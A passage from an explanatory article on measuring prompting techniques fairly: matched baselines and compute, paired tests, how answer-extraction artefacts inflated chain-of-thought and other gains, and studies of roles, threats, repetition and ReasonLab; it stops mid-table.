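If a researcher tries ten prompts for a new technique, the baseline should get ten as well. Choosing the best prompt for each on the test set inflates both scores, but the inflation roughly cancels in the difference. The repair O − B also shrinks, because at least one of the ten baseline prompts is likely to use a format that suits the model.

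Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, show how far unequal prompt search can change a ranking. They studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and classification and often take a short instruction. They tested six models on 11 tasks, with about 40 plausible instructions per task. Most models' published scores were above the median score across these instructions. Some were well below it, including those of the BGE models on several tasks, so a default prompt can overstate or understate a model's typical performance.

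In one study, one model used its best instruction on every task while the others kept their defaults. Under this setup, one BGE model rose from fifth place to third. When the other models used their worst instructions instead, any of the six could take first place. A developer can skew a comparison this way unintentionally, just by reporting the prompt that worked best during development. The study compares this to p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses and publishing the one that gives a significant result.

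A fair comparison also needs equal computation. Many techniques call the model several times per question, but a baseline can do the same by asking the question five times and taking the most common answer. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared seven reasoning strategies on this basis and found that sampling several step-by-step answers and taking a vote often matched or beat the more complex strategies. A common way to equalize computation is to give every method the same maximum number of tokens, but methods may use different shares of that limit. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) instead measures how much computation each method used, then finds the baseline's accuracy at that amount from a curve of accuracy against the number of samples.

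*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and repeated attempts, with equal computation and on held-out tasks. In scaffold search, a model repeatedly revises its own scaffold after looking at earlier failures. Previous studies had used the benchmark's own test cases during the search and then reported scores on the same tasks. They had also compared the result with a single attempt by the original scaffold, although the search had used many attempts.

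Wang and colleagues gave each method the equivalent of five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Without access to the test cases, the original scaffold solved 68.2% of tasks on average over three models, and the searched scaffold solved 67.4%. When the model made five independent attempts with the original scaffold and picked one, it solved 72.3%. With 89 tasks, the standard error is about 5 points, so the advantage of repeated attempts is uncertain, but there is no sign of a gain from the search.

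Some gains remain when budgets are equal. At the same budget, revising the scaffold for each game beat repeated refinement with a fixed scaffold by 80% on the long video games of ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on another set of games. Wang and colleagues suggest that games leave more room for improvement and give more detailed feedback than Terminal-Bench does.

### Comparing answers question by question

When two prompts face the same questions, a researcher can compare them one question at a time. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of questions, the standard error of their difference would be

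SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

With the same questions, Miller shows that it falls to

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × ρ)

where ρ is again the correlation between the results. For two prompts near 50% on 198 questions, the standard error is 5.0 points without pairing, 3.6 with a correlation of 0.5 and 2.2 with 0.8. Pairing costs nothing except keeping the answers to individual questions.

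McNemar's test, which Aali and colleagues used, considers only the questions that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the baseline gets 99 of 198 questions right and the technique gets 114, a gain of 7.6 points. Treated as separate samples, the two scores differ by about 1.5 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Suppose also that the technique fixed 25 of the baseline's errors and introduced 10 new ones. If the technique made no difference, each of these 35 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would happen about 1.7% of the time. The paired results are therefore fairly good evidence of a gain.

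Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces the noise further. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), this lowers the standard error of a paired difference on HumanEval from 4 points to 1 or 2. For some tests, the standard error needs to be corrected upward. DROP asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points for DROP when treating every question as independent and 1.34 when accounting for questions that share a passage.

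A paired test is valid only if the researcher chose both prompts before seeing the results. Hu and Tang note that picking the best of several candidates first, or reusing the same questions over several rounds, voids the test's guarantee. The test also doesn't measure the effect of other wordings, so a researcher has to run several prompts on each side of the comparison and report the range, as Sclar and colleagues proposed with FormatSpread. Reporting only the best prompt is risky even when all the candidates are reasonable, because *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the ranking of a fixed set of prompts changed substantially between random seeds and small samples of questions.

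### Which baseline is fair?

A researcher could object that these rules can erase the measured gain from any discovery. O is supposed to be the score of an ordinary prompt, but a baseline improved through a long search is no longer ordinary and may already contain the discovery. For example, by 2025 Aali and colleagues could treat the request to reason step by step as a low-effort default. Against that default, a technique consisting of the same request would gain nothing, even though its inventors had found something that most prompts lacked in 2020.

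The objection is sound, and it means that the right value of O depends on what the comparison is for.

One purpose of a comparison is to measure what users gained, and the right baseline for that is the prompt they actually used, however poor. Someone who had copied OpenAI's zero-shot translation prompt for Curie gained 9 BLEU points by adding ten examples. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen make a similar point about their own results, where a developer who tries a few instructions for a task can gain up to 10 points with almost no effort. Those points are equally useful to the developer whether they come from a new idea or from fixing a poor prompt.

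Another purpose is to find out what the model could do, which calls for the strongest possible baseline. Safety testers work this way. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks its researchers to exhaust the prompting techniques that might raise a score, and to find and fix glaring failures. It also asks for an appropriate baseline, a pilot study and checks for leaked data. NAAIMES (2026), in guidance for outside evaluators, likewise makes elicitation experiments a step in designing a test. With a better zero-shot prompt, Curie already scored 33.3 on translation, so the ten examples revealed almost no additional ability.

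To judge whether a technique deserves credit, the useful baseline lies between these two. It is the best prompt a competent researcher could have written without knowing the technique, given the same number of attempts and the same practice questions. Such a researcher could easily have written the plain translation labels, which consist of two language names and two colons. Another prompt from Reynolds and McDonell, which says that a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English", is harder to classify. It scored 32.9 on Curie, about the same as the labels, but 26.5 on Babbage, where the labels scored 23.5. If this prompt counts as ordinary, it sets the baseline on Babbage, and the labels with ten examples fall 2.4 points short of it, at 24.1. If praising the translator counts as a technique, the prompt should instead be compared with the baseline, where it gains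 3 points on Babbage and none on Curie.

Researchers can settle such cases by writing down what the baseline may contain before they run the experiment. They can also report the gains over both the commonly used prompt and the searched one. An estimate of a model's upper limit still needs a final score on unused questions. This matters more than in an ordinary comparison because a long search makes it more likely that the winning prompt scored best by chance.

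## How much of the gain from step-by-step prompting was real?

Step-by-step prompting is the best-known case of a small change to a prompt raising scores by tens of points. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced it by adding the working to the solved examples in a few-shot prompt:

```
Q: A shelf holds 4 boxes with 6 jars in each. Nina takes 5 jars. How many are left?
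A: There are 4 boxes with 6 jars each, so 4 x 6 = 24 jars. Nina takes 5, and 24 - 5 = 19. The answer is 19.
```

In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains examples with written-out working, and the model imitates them by writing out its own working before it answers. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and compared them with the same examples without the working. Including the working raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 15.6% to 46.9% for an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, and from 17.9% to 56.9% for Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters.

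Small models mostly got worse with step-by-step prompting. A GPT-3 model that Wei and colleagues presumed had 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4% accuracy on GSM8K. Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and often gave no answer that the scoring program could read.

### Asking for steps without examples

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, 2022) got much of the same effect by adding one sentence to the prompt, with no examples. Their procedure calls the model twice.

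1. The program adds "Let's think step by step." after the question, and the model writes its working.
2. The program builds a second prompt from the question, the sentence and the working. It ends this prompt with an answer phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model completes it.

The scoring program then takes the first number in the completion, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375. For other kinds of questions, it takes the first option letter or the first "yes" or "no".

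The baseline uses a single call and puts the answer phrase directly after the question:

```
Q: A shelf holds 4 boxes with 6 jars in each. Nina takes 5 jars. How many are left?
A: The answer (arabic numerals) is
```

This prompt leaves the model no room to write out its reasoning. On MultiArith, a set of 600 word problems that take several steps, the same GPT-3 model scored 17.7% with the baseline and 78.7% with the two-stage procedure. On GSM8K, its score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. With eight examples that didn't show reasoning, it scored 33.8% on MultiArith and 15.6% on GSM8K. With eight examples that did, it scored 93.0% and 48.7%.

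The size of the gain depends on the wording. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 different sentences on MultiArith. "Let's think step by step." did best, and "First," came close at 77.3%. "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which Reynolds and McDonell had suggested in 2021 without measuring its effect, scored 72.2%. "The answer is after the proof." scored 45.7%. Picking the best of 16 sentences on the test questions inflates the top score slightly by chance, but with 600 questions the standard error is less than 2 points.

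Seven of the 16 sentences did not encourage sensible reasoning. "It's a beautiful day." scored 13.1% and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as the baseline or worse. These sentences went through the same two calls as the successful ones, so the second call and its answer phrase did not produce the gain on their own.

### The same tests with a different answer phrase

Kojima and colleagues also repeated their experiments with the plain phrase "The answer is" instead of a phrase that names the expected format. The table gives accuracy with and without step-by-step prompting for each phrase. The last column compares each method's better score, so that both methods get the same number of attempts.

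| Test | Format-specific phrase | "The answer is" | Gain, best against best |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 → 78.7 | 22.7 → 79.3 | 56.6 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 → 40.7 | 12.5 → 40.5 | 28.2 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 22.4 → 33.5 | 22.4 → 31.9 | 11.1 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 58.8 → 62.1 | 58.7 → 63.7 | 4.9 |
| SingleEq (easy word problems) | 74.6 → 78.0 | 78.7 → 78.7 | 0.0 |
| AddSub (easy word problems) | 72.2 → 69.6 | 77.0 → 74.7 | −2.3 |
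| Last Letter | 0.2 → 57.6 | same phrase | 57.4 |
| Coin Flip | 12.8 → 91.4 | 53.8 → 87.8 | 37.6 |
| Shuffled Objects | 31.3 → 52.4 | 29.7 → 52.9 | 21.6 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3 → 67.5 | 33.6 → 61.8 | 18.2 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7 → 54.8 | 54.3 → 52.3 | 0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 → 64.6 | 72.6 → 64.0 | −8.0 |

StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, such as whether a pear would sink in water. Step-by-step prompting appears to gain 42.1 points with the format-specific phrase but loses 2.0 with the plain phrase. The baseline with the format-specific phrase is 12.7%, far below the 50% or so that guessing would give. Most of the model's baseline completions probably contained neither "yes" nor "no", and the program marked them wrong.

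With 54.3% as the ordinary score, 41.6 of the 42.1 points come from correcting the baseline and 0.5 from step-by-step prompting. In Wei and colleagues' few-shot results, the same GPT-3 model also scored about the same either way, with 65.9% for ordinary examples and 65.4% for examples that showed working. Other models did benefit on this test. PaLM rose from 68.6% to 77.8%, and Sprague and colleagues later found consistent gains for 10 of their 14 models.

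**Coin Flip** describes four people who each either flip a coin or leave it alone, and asks whether the coin is still heads up. Of the reported gain of 78.6 points, 41.0 came from the better phrase alone and 37.6 from the working. Without working, the model was only guessing even with the better phrase, and with working it was right about 90% of the time. When Wei and colleagues added working to the examples given to LaMDA, another Google model, its accuracy on a shorter version of the test rose from 49.0% to 99.6%.

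On MultiArith and GSM8K, the answer phrase makes little difference. At most 5.0 of the 61.0 points gained on MultiArith and 2.1 of the 30.3 on GSM8K come from repairing the answer format. The gain is just as stable on Shuffled Objects, where people swap objects and the model must say who ends up with what. Last Letter, which asks for the last letters of four names joined together, has only one pair of scores because its format-specific phrase was already "The answer is". The model almost never succeeded on this task without writing out its steps.

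The gain disappears on SingleEq and AddSub, which mostly need only one calculation. On CommonsenseQA, step-by-step prompting lowers the score under both phrases. Kojima and colleagues noticed that the model often gave several options on this dataset when it could not narrow them down to one.

The plain phrase is not always better. On Date Understanding, it lowered the baseline by 15.7 points, which made the gain from step-by-step prompting look 10 points larger. A researcher who tried only one phrase could not have known which test results it distorted.

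Averaged over the 12 tests, the gain falls from 26.6 points with the format-specific phrases to 18.8 when each method is tested with its better phrase. StrategyQA and Coin Flip, the two yes-or-no tests, account for almost nine tenths of the difference. Most of the original result therefore holds up, but two of its largest gains came partly or almost entirely from repairing a format problem.

### Why written steps help with arithmetic

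The models in these experiments are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A model that answers immediately therefore has the same number of layers to work with whether the problem takes one step or ten. If it writes its working first, each new token gets its own pass through the layers, with all the earlier tokens as input. In the jar example, once "24" is in the text, the model only has to subtract 5 from it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes the written tokens as a kind of recurrent state, a memory that the model updates as it goes.

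*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that written steps expand the range of problems a transformer can solve. Without them, transformers with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits for each stored value can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size. With T written steps, they can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* finds that the number of steps must grow fast enough with the input length. Logarithmic growth adds little power, while linear growth adds substantial power on sequential problems.

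Coin Flip fits this theory well because the answer depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even. This is the parity problem, a textbook example of a problem outside AC⁰. But the theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, so they do not rule out GPT-3 solving four flips without intermediate steps. PaLM solved the shorter version that way.

The experiments give more direct evidence. Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA on GSM8K with several substitutes for the working:

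| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 |
| Working, then answer | 14.3 |
| A row of dots as long as the equation, then answer | 6.4 |
| Answer, then working | 6.1 |
| Equation only, then answer | 5.4 |

The dots made the output longer but did not help, so length alone did not cause the gain. Working placed after the answer did not help either, which rules out the possibility that the examples simply reminded the model of relevant knowledge. The gain appeared only when the model wrote useful intermediate results before answering. It also didn't depend on one person's writing style, since examples written by two other researchers gave 15.5% and 17.6%.

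When LaMDA answered a GSM8K problem correctly, its reasoning was usually correct too. Wei and colleagues read 50 of its correct solutions and found only one or two that had reached the answer by luck. They caution that lucky answers are much more likely on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

Newer models still need to write out their reasoning on hard enough problems. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, 907 fairly easy competition problems. It solved 45% when it had to answer immediately. Adding a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after each problem raised this to 51%, so recent models can make some use of extra tokens that contain nothing useful. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, the model solved 90.6%. Filler accounts for about 6 points of the total gain, and written reasoning for the rest.

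Greenblatt assembled a new set of problems because the usual ones no longer gave a meaningful baseline. Opus 4.5 scored 80 to 90% on MATH and two American competition series without writing out any steps, and its accuracy was unrelated to the problems' difficulty. This suggests that it had memorized many answers. Memorization raises the baseline and makes the gain from step-by-step reasoning look too small, the opposite of the error on StrategyQA.

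Sprague and colleagues studied which part of solving a problem step-by-step working helps with. They had models write a plan for each problem, which for GSM8K was a short Python program. The model then answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step, or ordinary software ran the program. Having a plan did not account for most of the gain on math problems. Working through the steps accounted for more, and running the program did better still in most cases. Written steps are thus a slow and error-prone way to calculate, and they help most on problems with a lot of calculation.

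### Gains outside mathematics and logic

If extra computation is the main benefit, step-by-step prompting should help much less on questions that need little calculation. Sprague and colleagues tested this with a meta-analysis. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompting with direct answers, for a total of 1,218 comparisons.

Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking the state of a coin, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across these three categories, accuracy averaged 56.9% with step-by-step prompting and 45.5% without it. On all other tasks, it was 56.8% with and 56.1% without.

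Sprague and colleagues do not count the 0.7-point difference as a success, because the direct answers used less computation.

The meta-analysis takes each paper's baseline as published. If some of those baselines lost points to unreadable answers, as Kojima's did on StrategyQA, part of the average gain comes from making answers readable. The researchers' own experiments on 20 datasets are less exposed to this problem because they used tailored answer extraction. They showed the same pattern, with large gains in mathematics and formal logic and little or no gain on commonsense questions, reading comprehension and similar tests.

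"To CoT or not to CoT?" also tested for statistically significant gains from step-by-step prompting on the 13 datasets outside mathematics and formal logic. Across 14 models, 59 of the 182 comparisons showed a significant improvement under a strict threshold. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which contain many math questions. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. An equals sign is a crude but reasonable marker of questions that involve calculation.

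### Baselines that forbid working

Kojima's baseline made the model answer immediately. This probably lowered GPT-3's performance only slightly, because the model seldom wrote out its working unless a prompt encouraged it. Newer models often do so unasked, so the same baseline prevents them from working as they normally would.

In *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT each question in three ways: alone, with Kojima's answer phrase, and with "Let's think step by step."

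| Test | Question alone | Answer phrase | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.8 | 44.0 | 74.4 |
| MultiArith | 91.8 | 79.0 | 96.0 |
| AQuA | 53.5 | 31.1 | 53.9 |
| Shuffled Objects | 27.7 | 30.7 | 58.9 |
| Last Letter | 2.6 | 1.0 | 70.4 |

On GSM8K, ChatGPT scored 30.4 points higher with step-by-step prompting than with the answer phrase, almost exactly the gain Kojima and colleagues measured for GPT-3, but 1.4 points lower than with the question alone. ChatGPT already wrote out its working on arithmetic problems, and the answer phrase stopped it from doing so. On Last Letter and Shuffled Objects, ChatGPT did not write the steps unless the prompt asked for them, so the gains there are real even when compared with the question alone.

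Chen and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT saw these arithmetic tests, along with step-by-step instructions, during training. Their results are weak evidence of leaked test questions, because they would look the same if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to show its working on math problems in general. In the same study, ChatGPT scored between 20.0% and 34.0% on Coin Flip with all three prompts. This is below chance and far below GPT-3's 91.4% with the same sentence, so the scoring program probably missed some correct answers.

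Neither Kojima and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the question alone, and the ordinary examples in Wei and colleagues' prompts gave answers immediately. There is therefore little evidence that GPT-3 would not have written out steps without being asked. Chen and colleagues give one example, a problem about colored blocks, which GPT-3 answered with only a number, and an incorrect one, while ChatGPT solved it with algebra.

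The gain from step-by-step working can differ from the gain from asking for it. Researchers measure the first by comparing answers with working against immediate answers, and the second by comparing prompts that request working against prompts that let the model answer as it likes. The two gains were probably close for GPT-3. For ChatGPT on GSM8K, working raised accuracy by about 30 points, but asking for it added nothing. Sprague and colleagues used a baseline in which models were told to answer immediately, so their gains, including the 66.9-point maximum on school word problems, measure the effect of the working. A user would not necessarily gain as much by adding a request for working to an ordinary prompt.

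*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School study, tested eight models on the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, running every question 25 times in each condition. The "direct" prompt told the model to answer without explanation or thinking. The "step by step" prompt added only "Think step by step." The default prompt added no instruction about how to answer.

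Compared with direct answers, step-by-step prompting raised the average accuracy of three non-reasoning models, by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.7 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.4 for GPT-4o-mini, although the last gain was not statistically significant. The gains were smaller for models that reason before they answer, at 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3 points. Step-by-step prompting adds little for these models because they work through the problem anyway.

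The default condition is more useful for judging whether asking for step-by-step reasoning is worthwhile. Most default answers already included some short working, and Meincke and colleagues report that step-by-step prompts had little effect on models that already do this. The default condition also dropped a required sentence for stating the answer, so the comparison changed two things at once.

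Step-by-step prompting can also make a model less consistent, which an average score can hide. Meincke and colleagues ran each question 25 times and measured the share that a model got right every time. With step-by-step prompting, this share rose by 10.1 percentage points for Sonnet 3.5 but fell by 17.2 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Longer answers vary more from one run to the next, so a model can occasionally miss an easy question that it would have answered correctly straight away. This matters to someone who needs a correct answer every time, even if the average goes up.

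Step-by-step answers also took longer than direct answers. For the models without built-in reasoning, the increase was 35 to 600%, or about 5 to 15 seconds. For the reasoning models, it was 20 to 80%, or about 10 to 20 seconds, for a gain of at most 3 points.

### Do the worked examples still help?

Wei and colleagues' original method put solved examples in the prompt. For GPT-3 on MultiArith, eight worked examples scored 14 points higher than Kojima's sentence alone. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such examples still helped newer open models, including the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, on GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so the only difference was whether the prompt also contained examples.

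At first, examples in the prompt seemed to help on GSM8K. But two widely used test programs took the last number in the output as the answer, which often failed when a model put its answer in a box as instructed. Models given examples tended to copy the examples' closing sentence, which the programs could read. When Cheng and colleagues extracted the number in the box instead, the prompt without examples scored higher than all the others.

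That first comparison favored the prompt without examples, because the researchers had corrected the scoring only for that prompt. They then corrected it for every prompt and tried seven ways of choosing eight examples. In most cases the examples made no difference or lowered the score slightly. The few gains were typically around 0.2 points, too small to be meaningful. The examples' earlier advantage on these models was therefore spurious, since they had helped the scoring program find the answer without improving the models' mathematics.

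Some weaker models did benefit from examples. Llama-2-7B, the original Qwen-7B and Llama-3.2-1B all scored clearly higher with them, even with the corrected scoring. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these models had not learned enough reasoning patterns in training, so they relied on the examples to supply them.

Stronger models seem to make little use of the examples. When the researchers replaced half of the words in them with "XXX", Qwen2.5-72B scored about as well as before, and sometimes slightly better. Examples with better reasoning, written by the more capable models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, usually beat the traditional ones but rarely did better than the instruction alone.

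## Do the prompting techniques that followed hold up?

After "Let's think step by step", researchers and users tried many other additions to the prompt. Five became widely known:

| Addition | What the prompt contains | Original claim |
|---|---|---|
| Expert role | An instruction to answer as a specialist | Better answers from GPT-4 in 48.5% of comparisons |
| Emotional appeals, tips and threats | "This is very important to my career", or a promise or threat | A relative improvement of 115% for emotional appeals; anecdotes for tips and threats |
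| Plan-and-solve | An instruction to make a plan and then carry it out | An improvement on "Let's think step by step" |
| Self-generated examples | An instruction to write and solve similar problems first | Gains in mathematical reasoning |
| Prompt repetition | A second copy of the whole prompt | 47 significant gains in 70 tests, and no losses |

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, examined the first two claims. The 48.5% figure for expert roles came from a language model that compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and relevance as well as accuracy, so some answers could have won because they sounded more expert. The 115% figure for emotional appeals came from picking the best of eleven phrases after seeing the results. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged all eleven, the relative improvement was 2.58%,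 which would raise a score of 60% to about 61.5%.

They then ran their own tests on six models from 2022 to 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They hand-picked 750 questions from five reasoning benchmarks, leaving out faulty ones, and checked the automatic grading themselves. Expert roles and emotional appeals each added about 1 point on average, and neither gain was significant. Step-by-step prompting added nothing on average, probably because most of these models already wrote out some reasoning.

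This study could not have detected small gains. Each model answered only 150 questions per test, and even one model's 8.7-point gain was not significant. The results are good evidence against large, general improvements, but they provide little evidence either way about a gain of 2 or 3 points on a particular test.

### Expert roles

Larger studies also found no general benefit from expert roles. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four model families and found that the roles did not improve accuracy. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert roles often helped or made no difference, but sometimes hurt performance. Adding irrelevant details, such as a name or a color, frequently lowered scores, even for the largest models.

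Giving a model a role can change the style of its answers without making them more accurate. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that a general expert role raised the average rating of answers to advisory questions from 4.376 to 4.387, but lowered the average for conceptual questions from 4.435 to 4.330. The role added terminology and hedging, which made the answers seem more expert but harder to read.

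*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) compared expert roles with random ones. For a model trained on a reasoning model's outputs, any role raised the overall score, and a random role raised it more than an expert one. The paper attributes the gain to the longer prompt rather than to the role's expertise.

### Tips, threats and pass marks

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that models tend to do better when threatened. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight prompt additions on five models, including offers of $1,000 and a trillion dollars and threats to punch the model or kick a puppy. They ran the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro 25 times each.

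With eight prompt additions and five models, each benchmark had 40 comparisons with the plain prompt, of which about two would look significant by chance. Five were significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro, but most of the effects were small and some lowered scores. One addition, a fake email saying that the model would be shut down if it failed, sharply lowered the scores of two Gemini models on MMLU-Pro because they responded to the email instead of the question.

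The largest gain was almost 10 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro. The prompt told the model it was an expert who needed money for its mother's cancer treatment and would earn a billion dollars for a good job. The same prompt did not help the other models much. The gain is also probably an overestimate, because it was the best result among many comparisons on only 100 questions.

The same group's first report, *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), shows that the result of a comparison can depend on the pass mark. The researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each GPQA question 100 times and counted how many questions each model passed if it had to be right every time, at least 90 times, or at least 51 times. The table shows approximate pass rates, calculated from the report's margins over a 25% guessing score.

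| Model and prompt | 100 out of 100 | At least 90 | At least 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told how to format its answer | 30 | 36 | 47 |
| GPT-4o, not told | 22 | 30 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini, told how to format its answer | 30 | 33 | 39 |
| GPT-4o-mini, not told | 17 | 23 | 42 |

The format instruction clearly helps both models under the strictest pass mark but makes no significant difference under the most lenient one. It mainly made the models more consistent, which is of little use to someone who asks many times and takes a vote among the answers.

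Meincke and colleagues also conclude that, with the strictest pass mark, neither model was significantly better than guessing. Their 25% baseline for guessing is too high, because a person who guesses afresh each time has practically no chance of being right 100 times in a row. 25% is the score of someone who guesses once per question and repeats that guess.

The report also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". On single questions, GPT-4o's accuracy could be 61 points higher with the first wording or 63 points higher with the second. Across all 198 questions, these differences cancelled out. The tips and threats produced similar swings, from a gain of 36 points to a loss of 35. To benefit from these swings, a user would need to know in advance which wording works better for each question, and the researchers found no way to predict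 that.

### ReasonLab

Each of these studies used its own models, prompts and rules for reading answers. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, built a program that varies the technique and keeps the rest of the test the same. They ran eight techniques on ten multiple-choice question sets in subjects such as medicine, physics, competition mathematics and industrial sensors. The study covered about 4,300 questions and 27 configurations (a model with a reasoning setting), with 480,927 evaluations, each a single answer at temperature 0.

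Every prompt asked for the answer as a small JSON object, and a single procedure extracted the last such object from each output. If it found none, the program queried the model again, up to three attempts in total.

Twelve configurations ran all eight techniques. Eight were Llama, Mistral and Granite models that did not reason unless the prompt asked them to. The other four were open reasoning models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Qwen3. Within each group, every technique was tested on the same questions and models. The table shows average accuracy and the gain over the direct prompt, in points.

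| Technique | Without built-in reasoning | Gain | With built-in reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 48.27 | | 70.84 | |
| Self-generated examples | 52.96 | +4.69 | 70.46 | −0.37 |
| Plan-and-solve | 52.88 | +4.61 | 70.32 | −0.51 |
| Step by step | 52.68 | +4.41 | 70.69 | −0.14 |
| Step by step, as a reliability engineer | 52.52 | +4.25 | 70.33 | −0.50 |
| Step by step, with inductive reasoning | 52.19 | +3.92 | 70.67 | −0.17 |
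| Model-written background document | 47.17 | −1.09 | 67.89 | −2.95 |
| Repeated prompt | 47.12 | −1.15 | 70.45 | −0.39 |

Without built-in reasoning, all five techniques that ask the model to show its working beat the direct prompt. If the techniques had no effect, the chance of seeing gains like these would be less than one in a million. The five scores are within 0.77 points of each other, and none of the differences is statistically significant.

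The direct prompt asked only for the answer letter, which discouraged the model from reasoning first, much like the baseline that Kojima and colleagues used for GPT-3. Plan-and-solve scored 4.61 points higher than the direct prompt but only 0.20 higher than a plain step-by-step request. Self-generated examples scored 4.69 points higher than the direct prompt and 0.28 higher than the step-by-step request. If the step-by-step request is treated as the ordinary set-up, most of both gains come from correcting a weak baseline. Telling the model to reason as a reliability engineer lowered the plain step-by-step score by 0.16 points, although that role suits the questions about industrial sensors better than those about medicine.

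With built-in reasoning, no technique measurably helped. The only clear effect was a 2.95-point loss when the model wrote a background document and then answered from it.

The wrong extraction rule would have ranked self-generated examples, the best technique, last by a wide margin. That technique's prompt tells the model to write three practice problems, each with its answer in the same JSON form as the final one. When Preet and colleagues read the first JSON object instead of the last, the technique's score fell from 52.96% to 22.50%, because the program often graded the answer to a practice problem. The other techniques' scores changed by 0.10 points on average.

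Preet and colleagues conclude that prompting has a minor influence compared with reasoning. They compared two models' accuracy with reasoning off and on, after confirming that the models produced no reasoning tokens in the "off" setting. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.74 points, from 61.20% to 73.94%, but Claude Sonnet 4's by only 2.10 points. Making the reasoning budget eight times as large added only 0.5 to 2.1 points in the four model families they tested, because the models typically used less than a fifth of the larger budget.

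The 12.74-point gain from reasoning and the 4 to 5 points from prompting come from different models, so they don't show that reasoning helps three times as much as a good prompt. GPT-5.4 ran only with the direct prompt. Asking it to work step by step, with reasoning still off, might have recovered part of the 12.74 points.

### Why prompt repetition looked so good

The original claim that repeating the prompt helps has a plausible mechanism. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so if the answer options come before the question, the model processes them without any information from the question. With a second copy of the prompt, the model processes the options again after the question.

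Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested prompt repetition on seven models told not to reason. Repetition won 47 of 70 tests and lost none. Padding the prompt with dots to the same length did not help, so the gain did not come from length alone. In ReasonLab, however, repetition lowered accuracy by 1.15 points on the models without built-in reasoning. Preet and colleagues describe the loss as not significant. Their table gives a p-value of 0.017, but that would not survive a correction for seven comparisons.

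The choice of tests explains part of the difference. In 21 of Leviathan and colleagues' 70 tests, the options came before the question. Another 14 used two tasks that the researchers designed to show the benefit of repetition, such as finding the 25th name in a list of 50. On that task, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. Repetition should therefore be especially useful in half of the tests. Gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions in the usual order, with the question first. The two studies also had no models in common.

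In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-32B on five tests, stating each question either once or twice. They did this first with an instruction to answer directly, then with ordinary prompts that let the model work through the problem. The table gives the accuracy in each case.

| Test | Direct, once | Direct, twice | Working allowed, once | Working allowed, twice |
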